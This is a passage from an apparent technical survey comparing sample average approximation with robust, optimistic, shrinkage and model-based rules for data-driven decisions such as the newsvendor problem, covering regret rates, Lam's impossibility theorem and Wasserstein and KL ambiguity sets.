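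The proof uses the slope of the expected cost. SAA picks the order quantity where the slope of the average cost over the samples is almost zero. With t samples, the slope of the true expected cost at that quantity differs from zero by about 1/√t. Inside the interval, the density makes the expected cost curve upwards, so the excess cost is at most the slope squared divided by twice the curvature. This gives a regret of order 1/(f₀t) in period t, for a total of order log N / f₀. Outside the interval, the slope is at least of order f₀w. SAA's order quantity can be there only while 1/√t is larger than that, which lasts about 1/(f₀w)² periods. Regret in each of those periods is of order 1/√t, for a total of order 1/(f₀w).

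This argument doesn't rely on the best order being a quantile, so it also works when costs are not linear. For instance, storage may become more expensive as a warehouse fills up, or a shop may have to pay more per unit to cover a large shortage than a small one. The optimal order is then no longer a fixed quantile of demand, and the earlier proofs don't apply. Lyu and colleagues assume that demand has an upper limit, though the shop doesn't have to know it. For linear costs they can drop this assumption, but the bound is then slightly larger.

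For the lower bound, they constructed a family of demand densities that are high at both ends and equal to f₀ in the middle, where the optimal order lies. Because the middle has so little probability, a shift of size f₀ in the shape of the density moves the optimal order by a fixed distance, and the data contain little information about such a small shift. They also report that Besbes and Muharremoglu's widely cited 2013 proof of the log N lower bound may be flawed. As evidence, they give a policy whose regret stays bounded on the distributions used in that proof.

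Lyu and colleagues also address the apparent contradiction between their proof that SAA is optimal and Besbes and Mouchtaki's proof that it is not. The density condition rules out the two-point distributions behind the 26.8%, for which the 18th and 19th smallest samples can be as far apart as 0 and 1. Also, "optimal" in the cumulative results means optimal up to a constant factor, so a policy with 30% less regret than SAA in every period would be optimal in the same sense.

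## Can another rule beat SAA when data are plentiful?

SAA's regret shrinks as fast as any rule's, but another rule's regret could still be smaller by a constant factor. In smooth problems with plenty of data, achieving this requires correct information about the distribution beyond what the samples contain. Adding robustness or a penalty to SAA is not enough by itself, because any improvement shrinks faster than the regret does.

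### Lam's impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, studies families of rules with a parameter λ, where λ = 0 gives SAA. The parameter can be the weight of a penalty on the decision or the size of an ambiguity set around the empirical distribution. Lam proves that if λ goes to zero as the number of samples n grows, no choice of λ makes the leading term of the regret smaller than SAA's. The proof uses these assumptions:

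- The samples are independent draws from one distribution, and the number of quantities to decide stays fixed as n grows.
- The expected cost is smooth near the optimal decision x*, and its slope at x* is zero.
- The decision depends smoothly on the distribution and on λ. Its error is then an average of n independent terms with finite variance, plus λK for some fixed K, plus smaller terms.
- Moving the decision in the direction of K raises the expected cost.

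These assumptions exclude two-point demand, where the expected cost has a kink at the best order. They also exclude some heavy-tailed costs and problems with many unknowns and few samples of each. Lam extends the theorem to constrained problems, provided the learned decision eventually satisfies with equality the same constraints as the optimal one.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single decision. Because the slope is zero at x*, the regret of a decision with error e is about ½ce², where c is the curvature of the expected cost. By the central limit theorem, SAA's error is about Y/√n, where Y is normal with mean zero. The rule with parameter λ has an error of about Y/√n + λK, so its regret is

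½c · (Y/√n + λK)² = ½cY²/n + ½cλ²K² + cλKY/√n.

The term ½cY²/n is SAA's regret. The term ½cλ²K² is the cost of bias and is never negative. The term cλKY/√n can have either sign and averages zero. What happens next depends on how fast λ shrinks:

- If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, both extra terms are negligible, and the rule has the same leading regret as SAA.
- If λ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the bias term dominates, and the rule is worse than SAA by a growing factor.
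- If λ is about a/√n for some constant a, all three terms are of order 1/n. The rule then has a higher average regret than SAA, and the regret also varies more.

For the shop with normal demand and a critical quantile of 0.75, expected regret under SAA is 24.8/n, and the SAA order typically misses the best order by 28.6/√n units. Now the shop adds 10/√n units to every SAA order, which is 1.4 units with a year of weekly sales. If the SAA order was 28.6/√n too high, the regret rises from 24.8/n to 45.1/n. If it was that much too low, the regret falls to 10.5/n. These average 27.8/n, which is higher than under SAA, and subtracting 10/√n units would give the same average.

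Lam compares the whole distribution of regret, not only its average, using second-order stochastic dominance. Under this standard, one regret is at least as good as another if everyone who wants low regret and dislikes uncertainty about it would accept the first in place of the second. This means the average of u(regret) is no higher for the first, for every convex, nondecreasing function u. Equivalently, the worse regret has the same distribution as the better one plus a non-negative amount and then noise that averages zero whatever the total so far. Here the bias term is the non-negative amount, and the remaining term is the noise, because Y is as likely to be positive as negative for any given value of Y².

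The theorem applies to several common methods. A small divergence ball of radius r adds a multiple of √r times the standard deviation of the cost to the sample average, so √r plays the role of λ. A radius proportional to 1/n therefore shifts the decision by an amount of order 1/√n, and in this case the leading regret is strictly worse than SAA's. If the cost is convex in a single uncertain quantity, a Wasserstein ball adds r times the steepest slope of the cost. For the newsvendor, a Wasserstein ball leaves the order unchanged, so K is zero. Lam also covers Bayesian rules, which minimise the average cost over a posterior distribution. The theorem does not cover moment sets such as Scarf's, because their decisions generally do not converge to the optimal one.

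Older theorems in statistics support the same conclusion. The local asymptotic minimax theorem implies that, when nothing is known about the distribution, no well-behaved estimate of x* can be more accurate than SAA's for large n. Lam's proof keeps the distribution fixed and varies the rule, and it uses little more than the symmetry of Y.

### Shrinking an estimate towards zero

Suppose the decision x is an estimate of a mean m, and the cost is (x − ξ)², where ξ has mean m and variance s². The regret of x is (x − m)². SAA uses the sample mean, and its expected regret is s²/n. Now multiply the sample mean by 1 − λ, which is the effect of a penalty on x². The expected regret becomes

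(1 − λ)² · s²/n + λ² · m².

Shrinking lowers the variance and adds a bias of λm. The best choice is λ = (s²/n)/(m² + s²/n), and it lowers the expected regret from s²/n to

(s²/n) · m²/(m² + s²/n).

With m = s = 1, the gain is 1/(n + 1) of SAA's regret, which is 20% at n = 4 and about 1% at n = 100. Since SAA's regret is 1/n, the gain is of order 1/n².

The best λ also depends on m and s, which the decision maker does not know. Suppose she uses λ = 1/(n + 1), which is best when m = s = 1, but the true mean m is 3 and s is 1. With four samples, her expected regret is 0.52, more than twice the 0.25 of SAA. For the same s and sample size, this λ beats SAA only if m is between −1.5 and 1.5.

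Statisticians have long known that ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients, can lower the average error of least squares. Lam gives two reasons why this does not contradict the theorem. First, the average gain is of order 1/n², so it becomes negligible relative to the regret as n grows. Second, the penalty raises or lowers the regret, depending on the sample, by an amount of order 1/n^(3/2), which is larger than the average gain. In the example with n = 100, shrinking lowers the regret from 0.0100 to 0.0079 if the sample mean is 1.1, but raises it to 0.0119 if the sample mean is 0.9. The average gain is only 0.0001. The first reason is stronger, because the extra variation does not make shrinking a bad idea here. With normal data, shrinking also lowers the average squared regret by 2%, so someone who especially dislikes large regrets would still prefer the shrunken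 estimate.

### Robust and optimistic rules with finite data

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that some robust or optimistic rule almost always has a better expected result than SAA. They wrote their paper independently of Lam's, and the two papers appeared online a day apart.

An optimistic rule reverses DRO by choosing the decision that does best under the most favourable distribution near the data. Gotoh and colleagues call this distributionally optimistic optimisation. They use one parameter, δ, for both kinds of rule. Positive values give robust rules, negative values give optimistic ones, and zero gives SAA.

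Their argument splits the regret into two parts. The first is the regret of the decision that the rule would reach with unlimited data, which is zero for SAA and grows like δ² because the expected cost is flat at its minimum. The second comes from the random scatter of the learned decision around that limit. It is of order 1/n for SAA, and changing δ raises or lowers it by an amount proportional to δ/n. When δ is small enough, this change outweighs the δ² loss, so either a small positive or a small negative δ beats SAA, unless the scatter part does not respond to δ at all. The best δ is of order 1/n and the gain is of order 1/n², as in the shrinkage example. For quadratic costs, a robust rule beats SAA if it reduces the scatter, and an optimistic rule beats SAA if robustness would increase it.

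In their inventory example, a shop buys at 9 and sells at 10, so the best order is the 0.1 quantile of demand. Demand exceeds 250 by an average of 10 units nine times out of ten, and otherwise falls short of 250 by an average of 60. Across 5,000 simulated data sets of 30 demands each, SAA earned 189 on average and the best optimistic rule earned 193, while every robust rule did worse than SAA. A shop that knew the demand distribution would order 250 and earn about 191 on average, so the simulated figures must include some error, and the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone. The newsvendor reward also has a kink, so the example illustrates the theorem without satisfying its smoothness conditions.

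The optimistic rule makes the expected reward more sensitive to changes in the distribution. Gotoh and colleagues measure this sensitivity by how fast the expected reward falls when the distribution moves away from the data in the worst direction. For smooth divergences, the sensitivity is proportional to the variance of the reward. Optimistic rules raise it and robust rules lower it, each by an amount proportional to δ. In the inventory example, the optimistic rule's gain of 4 came with a large increase in variance.

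It is also hard to tell which sign of δ is right. Gotoh and colleagues tried to choose δ with the bootstrap, which simulates new data sets by resampling the old one. In the inventory example, this gave the correct sign in 88% of trials with 30 samples but only 49% with 15, about the same as guessing at random.

The two papers are compatible because Lam's theorem concerns the part of the regret that shrinks like 1/n, while the gain found by Gotoh and colleagues shrinks like 1/n². Lam's formula for the decision leaves out the effect of λ on the scatter. That effect is too small to matter in the limit, but it produces the gain with finite data.

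### What extra information buys

In Lam's theorem, λ goes to zero because a fixed λ would normally leave a permanent bias. Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, work out when λ can stay fixed without that bias. They call an improvement first-order if the ratio of the rule's expected regret to SAA's converges to a value below 1 as n grows.

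They write many rules as SAA's decision plus λ times the sample average of some function M. This function represents side information, meaning a claim that M averages zero under the true distribution at the optimal decision. The change in expected regret relative to SAA is then

λ²B/2 + λC/n + λ²V/(2n),

up to smaller terms. B measures the squared bias and is zero if the claim is true. C is the covariance between the random error in the average of M and SAA's own error, and V is the variance of the error in M, both weighted by the curvature of the cost.

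If B is positive, the best λ is about −C/(nB), and the gain is C²/(2Bn²). This happens in the shrinkage example, where the implicit claim is that the mean is zero. If B is zero, the best λ is −C/V, which does not depend on n, and the gain is C²/(2Vn). For a single decision, this gain is a fixed share of SAA's regret, equal to the squared correlation between the two errors. A first-order improvement therefore requires side information that is correct and correlated with SAA's error, and a λ that does not shrink to zero as n grows.

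Suppose the shop with normal demand knows for certain that demand exceeds 90 exactly half the time, but knows nothing else about the distribution. If only 40% of its recorded demands exceed 90, the sample is probably too low overall, and so is the SAA order. The squared correlation between the two errors is 1/3, so the shop can lower its leading regret from 24.8/n to 16.5/n. The best λ is −33, which means ordering

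SAA order − 33 · (share of samples above 90 − 0.5).

Four of the shop's ten recorded demands exceed 90, so the order rises from 99 to 102.3. The oracle's order is 104.2.

But if the claim is wrong and demand exceeds 90 only 45% of the time, the rule shifts every order by about 1.7 units however much data the shop has. The shift costs about 0.083 per period, which cancels the gain once the shop has roughly 100 observations.

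Lam and Wang point out that simulation analysts call the same method control variates. To estimate an unknown average, they also record a related quantity whose average is known, and use the error in its sample average to correct the estimate. For optimisation, the side information can come from the shape of the distribution, such as symmetry or a known frequency of stockouts, from features that stay the same across several data sets, or from averages known from elsewhere. The decision maker can estimate the best λ from the data without losing any of the leading gain. If M is unrelated to SAA's error, the estimated λ is close to zero and the decision stays close to SAA's.

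### Robust rules under normal and Laplace noise

A robust rule with a fixed radius also uses side information, even if unintentionally. Lam and Wang show this with linear regression and a chi-squared ambiguity set. They also allow a negative radius, which represents an optimistic rule. The table shows whether the best radius gives a first-order improvement over SAA. The Laplace distribution is symmetric like the normal, but has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

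| Noise | Squared loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Yes | Yes |
| Normal | No | Yes |
| Laplace | Yes | No |
| Exponential, shifted to have mean zero | No | No |
| Student's t, more than 4 degrees of freedom | Yes | Yes |

The simplest case is estimating a mean under squared loss. Write ε for the noise in one sample and σ² for its variance. The chi-squared rule then adds a multiple of the sample average of

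ε³ − 3σ²ε

to SAA's estimate. This quantity averages zero if the noise is symmetric, so the hidden claim is correct for every distribution in the table except the shifted exponential. Its covariance with SAA's error is E[ε⁴] − 3σ⁴. That is zero for normal noise, 3σ⁴ for Laplace noise and −1.2σ⁴ for uniform noise.

The sign of the covariance determines whether a robust or an optimistic rule is better. A robust rule adds a positive multiple of the extra quantity, because it gives more weight to samples with large losses. This helps with uniform noise, where the extreme samples are the most informative about the centre. With Laplace noise it increases the regret, and only the optimistic version, which gives less weight to outliers, beats SAA. The squared correlation is 1/7, so the best optimistic rule of this kind lowers the leading regret by 14%. DRO therefore improves on SAA under Laplace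 noise only if the term "DRO" includes the optimistic version.

Under absolute loss, the results for normal and Laplace noise are reversed. Some radius gives a first-order improvement over SAA for normal noise, but none does for Laplace noise. This is because SAA then uses the sample median, which is the maximum likelihood estimate for Laplace noise, so it already uses the data as efficiently as possible. The same is true of the sample mean for normal noise.

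Lam and Wang also simulated squared-loss regression. With normal noise, the best radius shrank towards zero as n grew, and the gain over SAA was not significant. With Laplace and t-distributed noise, the best radius stayed away from zero, and the rules cut regret substantially. Lam and Wang chose each radius using the true distribution, so a real decision maker would probably gain less. In most applications, a fixed radius moves the decision away from the optimum even with unlimited data, so existing DRO methods rarely achieve a first-order improvement.

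### Estimating a model and then optimising

A decision maker who knows the type of distribution has much stronger side information. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare SAA with two ways of using a parametric model, which is a family of distributions with a few unknown parameters:

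- In estimate-then-optimise (ETO), the decision maker fits the parameters by maximum likelihood and then picks the best decision for the fitted distribution.
- In integrated estimation-optimisation (IEO), the decision maker picks the parameters whose best decision has the lowest average cost on the data.

If the family contains the true distribution, ETO has the lowest regret for large n, followed by IEO and then SAA. The ranking holds under first-order stochastic dominance, which is stricter than second-order dominance, so for every level of regret, ETO has the lowest probability of exceeding it. ETO comes first because regret is again a quadratic function of the decision's error, and maximum likelihood has the smallest possible error variance for large n by the Cramér-Rao bound.

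For the shop with normal demand, ETO orders the sample mean plus 0.674 times the sample standard deviation. Its expected regret is 16.4/n, about a third less than SAA's 24.8/n. IEO doesn't improve on SAA here. Any order is optimal for some normal distribution, so IEO can choose the order with the lowest average cost on the sample, which is the SAA order. IEO differs from SAA only if the model restricts the decision, for example if one parameter determines the demand for several products.

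Even ETO can be improved slightly when data are finite. Lam mentions operational statistics, a method that searches a class of simple rules for one that works well for every parameter value. Suppose demand is exponential with an unknown mean, and q is still 0.75. ETO orders 1.386 times the sample mean. With ten samples, ordering 1.343 times the sample mean gives lower expected regret whatever the true mean is. If the true mean is 90, the expected regret is 12.0 for SAA, 8.3 for ETO and 8.2 for the adjusted rule, so nearly all of the improvement over SAA comes from using the exponential model.

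If the family does not contain the true distribution, the ranking reverses, with SAA best, IEO second and ETO last. SAA converges to the best decision, and IEO to the best decision that the family can produce. ETO converges to the decision for the distribution in the family that is closest to the truth in KL divergence, which may predict costs poorly. If the shop assumes normal demand but demand is exponential with mean 90, its ETO order settles at 150.7 instead of the optimal 124.8. Its regret then settles at 3.4 per period, while SAA's regret of about 135/n falls below that after some 40 observations.

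### When the model is slightly wrong

Most models are neither exactly right nor badly wrong. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies this middle ground by letting the distance between the true distribution and the model shrink as n grows. This is a mathematical device that keeps the model's error comparable to the sampling error, which would otherwise become negligible beside it. The paper distinguishes three cases, and IEO ranks between the other two methods wherever the table gives a ranking.

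| Distance from the model | Bias of the decision | Variance of the decision | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: shrinks faster than 1/√n | Negligible for all | ETO lowest, SAA highest | ETO lowest, SAA highest |
| Balanced: shrinks like 1/√n | None for SAA, largest for ETO | ETO lowest, SAA highest | No fixed ranking |
| Severe: shrinks more slowly than 1/√n | None for SAA, largest for ETO | Negligible for all | SAA lowest, ETO highest |

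The shop example illustrates why 1/√n is the dividing line. If demand is close to normal, ETO's lower variance saves about 8.4/n compared with SAA. If the model's limiting order is Δ units from the best one, the bias costs about 0.030 · Δ². ETO is therefore better only if Δ is below about 16.7/√n, which falls from 5.3 units with ten samples to 2.3 with a year of weekly sales and 0.5 with a thousand samples.

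The direction of the model's error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that the bias depends on how the error lines up with the difference between a method's response and SAA's response to the same small change in the distribution. Some errors do almost no harm. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, and the true density is a standard normal density multiplied by 1 + tz (set to zero where that is negative) and rescaled. The true distribution is not normal for any t above zero, but for small t the factor 1 + tz has nearly the same effect as moving the mean, so maximum likelihood adjusts for it and the leading bias is zero.

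Lan and colleagues tested the theory on a newsvendor with several products, a leftover cost of 5 and a shortage cost of 1. Their model had a single parameter θ and treated demand for product j as normal with mean jθ and variance 1. For both directions of error they tried, ETO had the lowest regret in the mild case and SAA in the severe case. IEO did best in the balanced case, although the theory does not guarantee this.

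A shop can't reliably tell which case it is in, because in the balanced case the true distribution is so close to the model that no statistical test is guaranteed to detect the difference, even with a very large sample.

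## What does a robust rule guarantee that SAA does not?

A robust rule can come with a predicted cost that the true expected cost exceeds only with a small chosen probability, such as 5%. SAA's predicted cost has no such guarantee. It is too low on average, and more data makes the shortfalls smaller but not rare. The robust guarantee covers only the prediction, so the robust decision may not have lower regret than SAA's. A prediction that is almost never too low may also be several times the true cost.

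### Why SAA predicts too low a cost

Write A(x) for the average cost of order x over the n samples. For a fixed order this average is unbiased, but SAA reports the lowest average over all orders. In every data set and for every x,

min over y of A(y) ≤ A(x), and therefore E[min over y of A(y)] ≤ E_F[cost(x, ξ)].

The second inequality also holds for the oracle's order, so SAA's predicted cost is on average at most the oracle's cost. The true expected cost of SAA's order is never below the oracle's cost, so on average SAA predicts less than the shop will pay. This underestimate is called the optimizer's curse, a name that *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) traces to the decision analysts Smith and Winkler, who used it in 2006.

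In some problems the prediction is never too high. Suppose demand is 50 with probability 0.75 and 150 with probability 0.25, and b = 3 and h = 1 as before. An order of 50 costs 3 · 100 · 0.25 = 75 on average, and an order of 150 costs 100 · 0.75 = 75. Every order in between also costs 75, so the shop pays 75 whatever SAA does. With ten samples, the predicted cost depends only on how many of them are high:

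| High demands among ten | Probability | SAA's order | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 18.8% | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 28.2% | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 150 | 70 |
| 4 | 14.6% | 150 | 60 |
| 5 or more | 7.8% | 150 | 50 or less |

The average prediction is 52.5, and the true cost exceeds the prediction in every data set. With more samples the prediction gets closer to 75. It can never exceed 75, and it can equal 75 only if exactly a quarter of the demands are high.

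Smooth problems are less extreme. The sample average and the true expected cost are then curves of nearly the same shape whose lowest points are slightly apart. SAA's prediction is below the sample average at the oracle's order by about as much as the regret, so the true cost exceeds the prediction by about twice the regret on average. For the shop with normal demand, this average gap is 49.6/n, or about 1.0 with a year of weekly sales. Sampling noise in the average cost has a standard deviation of about 3.0 at that sample size, about three times the average gap, so the true cost exceeds the prediction a little over 60% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it does so about 53% of the time.

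The chance that SAA's predicted cost is too low does not fall below half, because the average cost of even a fixed decision is too low about half the time. Van Parys and colleagues prove this with the central limit theorem for a cost that doesn't depend on the decision. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated a newsvendor with b = 19, h = 1 and roughly normal demand. With 100 samples, SAA's prediction was below the oracle's cost 65% of the time. The prediction rises on average as data accumulate, so a manager who looked only at SAA's predictions would conclude that more data make things worse.

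Choosing the order on one half of the data and estimating its cost on the other half removes the optimistic bias, because the second half had no part in the choice. A margin from Student's t distribution then turns the estimate into an upper limit on the cost. Bertsimas and colleagues tested this method with a target reliability of 80%. It worked for the newsvendor, although the order varied about twice as much from one data set to the next as SAA's did. It failed for a portfolio of ten securities with long-tailed returns, where the limit held only 50–60% of the time. The t approximation there needed more than ten million samples to become accurate.

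### Covering the true distribution

DRO predicts the cost of an order x as its highest expected cost over an ambiguity set 𝒫 built from the data. If 𝒫 contains the true distribution F, this prediction is at least the expected cost under F for every order at once, including the order that the shop picks after looking at the data. So if 𝒫 contains F with probability at least 1 − β, the predicted cost of the chosen order is at least its true expected cost with probability at least 1 − β.

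The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the cost and does not need a large sample. The hard part is building the set. The set of all distributions would always contain F, but its prediction would be useless. A good set contains F with the required probability, is otherwise small, and shrinks towards F as n grows.

### Sets from goodness-of-fit tests

Bertsimas and colleagues build such sets from statistical tests. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a data set could plausibly have come from a given distribution, and at a significance level of 20% it wrongly rejects the true distribution at most 20% of the time. The set of all distributions that the test doesn't reject therefore contains F with probability at least 80%. They call the resulting method Robust SAA. Conversely, any set that covers F with probability 1 − β defines a test.

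For a single uncertain quantity, the best-known choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap Q between a candidate's cumulative distribution function and the empirical one. The allowed gap doesn't depend on F and is about 1.07/√n at 20% significance.

The worst distribution in this set is easy to describe for the newsvendor. The adversary takes the cheapest 2Q of probability, which belongs to demands close to the order, and puts half of it on the lowest possible demand and half on the highest. The best order makes the costs at the two edges of the removed block equal. This gives

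order = (1 − q) · (sample at rank ⌈n(q − Q)⌉) + q · (sample at rank ⌊n(q + Q) + 1⌋),

provided Q is smaller than both q and 1 − q. With ten demands and q = 0.75 the allowed gap is 0.32, so the formula doesn't apply yet.

Suppose instead that the shop has 100 recorded demands, spread like a normal distribution with mean 90 and standard deviation 21, and knows that demand lies between 0 and 250. Then Q is 0.107, and the formula averages the 65th and 86th smallest demands, about 97.8 and 112.2, with weights 0.25 and 0.75. The order is therefore 108.6, compared with 103.8 for SAA. The predicted cost is about 83, while the true expected cost of this order is about 27. Moving 10.7% of the probability to 0 and another 10.7% to 250 accounts for 57 of the 83. The prediction is reliable as an upper bound, but a manager who budgeted that amount would set aside about three times the true expected cost.

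Those 57 units depend on the assumed limit of 250. If demand has no known upper limit, the adversary can move its share of the probability arbitrarily far out, and the predicted cost of every order is infinite. Bertsimas and colleagues prove this for all the standard one-dimensional tests. They add a second test, on the mean, to rule out distributions whose mean is far from the sample mean. If the first test wrongly rejects F with probability at most 15% and the second with probability at most 5%, the combined set still covers F at least 80% of the time.

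The excess shrinks like 1/√n, and the prediction converges to the oracle's cost. In the example, the 101st observation would lower the predicted cost by about 0.29. Bertsimas and colleagues call the reduction from one more observation the price of data. In their newsvendor experiments, their approximation of it was almost identical to the true value.

### Why fixed moments are not enough

Older data-driven sets, such as the one Delage and Ye proposed in 2010, contain the distributions whose mean and covariance are close to those of the sample. They can also cover F with any chosen probability. But as n grows, they shrink to Scarf's set, which contains every distribution with the true mean and covariance, and not to F alone.

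For the shop with normal demand, the order therefore converges to Scarf's 102.1 rather than the oracle's 104.2. This raises the expected cost by about 0.5%. The predicted cost, however, converges to 36.4, about 36% above the shop's actual expected cost, and more data will not remove this gap. Bertsimas and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation, where the cost predicted by Delage and Ye's method approached Scarf's bound.

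They explain this in terms of statistical tests. A test that uses only the mean and covariance can never reject a wrong distribution that matches F in both, so the adversary can keep choosing that distribution however much data is collected. For the decision and the prediction to converge to the oracle's for every well-behaved cost, the test must eventually reject any sequence of distributions that doesn't approach F. They call this property uniform consistency, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has it.

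A weaker test is enough if the distributions it can't rule out all give the same expected cost. If the cost is a quadratic function of the uncertain quantities, its expected value depends only on their means and covariances, and the moment sets do converge. Similarly, a shop that sells several products can test each product's demand separately if its total cost is a sum over products, because the expected cost then doesn't depend on how the demands move together. Joint movement would matter to an investor, because the risk of a portfolio depends on whether its securities fall at the same time.

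### How large a Wasserstein ball has to be

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for Wasserstein balls. They rely on a bound from probability theory on how far the empirical distribution is likely to be from F. If the uncertain quantity has d components, with d ≠ 2, and n is not too small, a ball of radius

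r = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂ n))^(1/max(d, 2))

contains F with probability at least 1 − β. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails of F. The tails must be light: for some a > 1, the average of exp(‖ξ‖^a) must be finite. Normal demand satisfies this, but exponential demand does not.

A Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball around the data can't give this kind of coverage if demand is continuous. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, every distribution P with finite KL(P̂, P) must put positive probability on each recorded value. A continuous distribution puts zero probability on any single value, so a ball defined by this divergence contains the true distribution with probability zero.

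The exponent 1/max(d, 2) is a serious weakness of the Wasserstein radius because it makes the radius shrink slowly when there are many products. Halving the radius takes four times as much data for one product and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much for ten. In ten dimensions, n points are spread so thinly that a typical possible outcome is far from all of them, and the distance to the nearest one shrinks only like n^(−1/10). Turning the empirical distribution into a continuous one requires moving probability over that distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that the rate is essentially the best possible for covering F, so a better proof could not avoid the problem.

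A prediction can be reliable even if the ball misses F, as long as the ball contains some distribution under which the chosen decision costs at least as much as it does under F. For the shop with normal demand and 52 recorded weeks, the empirical distribution is on average about 3.7 units of demand from the true one in Wasserstein distance, so a ball of radius 2 usually misses the true distribution. Such a ball raises the predicted cost by 3 · 2 = 6, which is twice the standard deviation of the sampling noise and more than enough to offset the optimistic bias. The true cost exceeds the prediction less than 5% of the time.

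Later work uses this freedom to choose much smaller radii. Blanchet and colleagues looked for the smallest ball that contains at least one distribution for which the oracle's decision is optimal. They showed that its radius shrinks like 1/√n in any fixed dimension, but only in the limit of large n. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved a bound for finite n. Under conditions on F and on the cost functions, a radius of order 1/√n (up to logarithmic factors) is enough for

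true expected cost ≤ worst-case cost over the ball + a term of order 1/n

to hold with high probability for all decisions at once. The constants depend only mildly on d in the applications he considers, including portfolio choice and a newsvendor who predicts demand from other variables.

The 1/√n rate comes from comparing costs instead of distributions. For a fixed decision, the average cost over n samples differs from the true expected cost by order 1/√n, whatever the dimension. The error is larger for decisions whose cost is more sensitive to the uncertain quantity, and the ball adds more to the cost of those decisions. Gao's theorem extends this to the decision chosen from the data, with an extra term that is usually negligible. For a shop with 52 observations, though, a radius from theory is only a starting point, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing the radius by resampling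 the data.

### Why the newsvendor's order can stay the same

Duality shows why a Wasserstein ball leaves the newsvendor's order unchanged. It replaces the search over all distributions in the ball with a search over a single number λ, the price that the adversary pays per unit of distance. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the worst-case expected cost of a decision x equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + average over i of max over z of (cost(x, z) − λ · |z − ξᵢ|) ].

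For each recorded demand ξᵢ, the adversary picks the new value z that gains the most after paying for the move. In the newsvendor problem with b = 3 and h = 1, the cost rises by 3 for each extra unit of very high demand. If λ is below 3, sending z to infinity gives an unlimited gain, so such a λ can't be the minimum. If λ is 3 or more, no move pays for itself, and the inner maximum is simply cost(x, ξᵢ). The best λ is therefore 3, and the worst-case cost is

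sample average of cost(x, ξ) + 3r.

In general, the Lipschitz constant of the cost replaces the 3. This constant is the most the cost can change when the uncertain quantity moves by one unit, and Gao states the result in this form. The ball adds at most the radius times this constant, and exactly that much if the uncertain quantity is unbounded and the cost reaches its steepest slope far from the data.

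For the newsvendor, the constant is the larger of b and h for every order, so only the predicted cost changes. Besbes and Mouchtaki credit this observation to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. In other problems the constant depends on the decision. Suppose an analyst predicts y by θz and incurs a loss of |y − θz|. Moving z by one unit changes the loss by up to |θ|, so a ball that lets only z move adds r · |θ| to the predicted loss. This penalty on large coefficients changes the chosen θ.

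The equivalence for the newsvendor also breaks down if demand has an upper limit, because the adversary cannot move demand past it. If demand must lie between 62 and 140, the robust order for the ten recorded demands stays at 99 up to a radius of 5.25. At that radius the adversary has moved all the probability on the recorded 108, and half of that on the recorded 99, to 140, and beyond it the order starts to rise.

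The way the ball measures distance matters as well. The Wasserstein distance used so far is the case p = 1, called type-1. The type-2 distance (p = 2) averages squared distances, so a long journey costs much more. If the shop has a single recorded demand ξ₁, a type-2 ball of radius r contains the distributions for which the average of (D − ξ₁)² is at most r². The same duality with squared distances gives the order

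ξ₁ + r · (b − h) / (2√(bh))

and a predicted cost of r√(bh). This is Scarf's rule, with ξ₁ in place of the mean and r in place of the standard deviation. With b = 3 and h = 1 the shop orders 0.577r more than it sold before, while a type-1 ball of any size leaves the order at ξ₁.

*Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies this one-sample problem for a product with a thin profit margin. For some radius, the type-2 order is on average close to the oracle's and earns consistently high revenue, unlike the type-1 order. The difference persists with more data if the radius stays large. In an example with 1,000 samples and a type-2 radius of 10, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) reports an SAA order of 116.60 and a robust order of 111.54.

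Type-2 balls are also necessary for some costs. If the cost is ξ² and all the data are at zero, the adversary can move a probability of r/ρ to the value ρ without leaving a type-1 ball of radius r. This raises the expected cost by rρ, which grows without limit as ρ increases, so the predicted cost is infinite for every positive radius.

### The least conservative reliable prediction

Van Parys and colleagues ask which prediction method achieves the reliability the decision maker wants with the lowest predicted costs. They assume that the uncertain quantity takes one of d known values, and they consider every rule that predicts a decision's cost from data and depends continuously on the empirical distribution. They require the probability of out-of-sample disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), whatever the true distribution is.

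Their theorem says that one rule is best. Its predicted cost for a decision x is

the maximum of E_P[cost(x, ξ)] over all P with KL(P̂, P) ≤ r,

where P̂ is the empirical distribution. Any other rule that meets the requirement predicts at least as high a cost for every decision and every data set. The same holds for the predicted cost of the chosen decision. Nothing in the requirement mentions ambiguity sets, so DRO comes out of the theorem without being put into it.

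The proof uses Sanov's theorem, a classical result on unlikely samples. If the true distribution is P, the probability that the data look like a different distribution P′ is about e^(−n · KL(P′, P)). The rest takes two steps:

- The KL rule meets the requirement. Its prediction can be too low only if the true distribution lies outside the ball, so that KL(P̂, P) > r. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of such data falls at least as fast as e^(−rn).
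- No rule can predict less. Suppose a rule predicts a lower cost than the KL rule for some data P′. Then some distribution P with KL(P′, P) < r makes the decision more expensive than predicted. If P is the true distribution, data close to P′ occur with a probability that falls more slowly than e^(−rn), and each time the prediction is too low.

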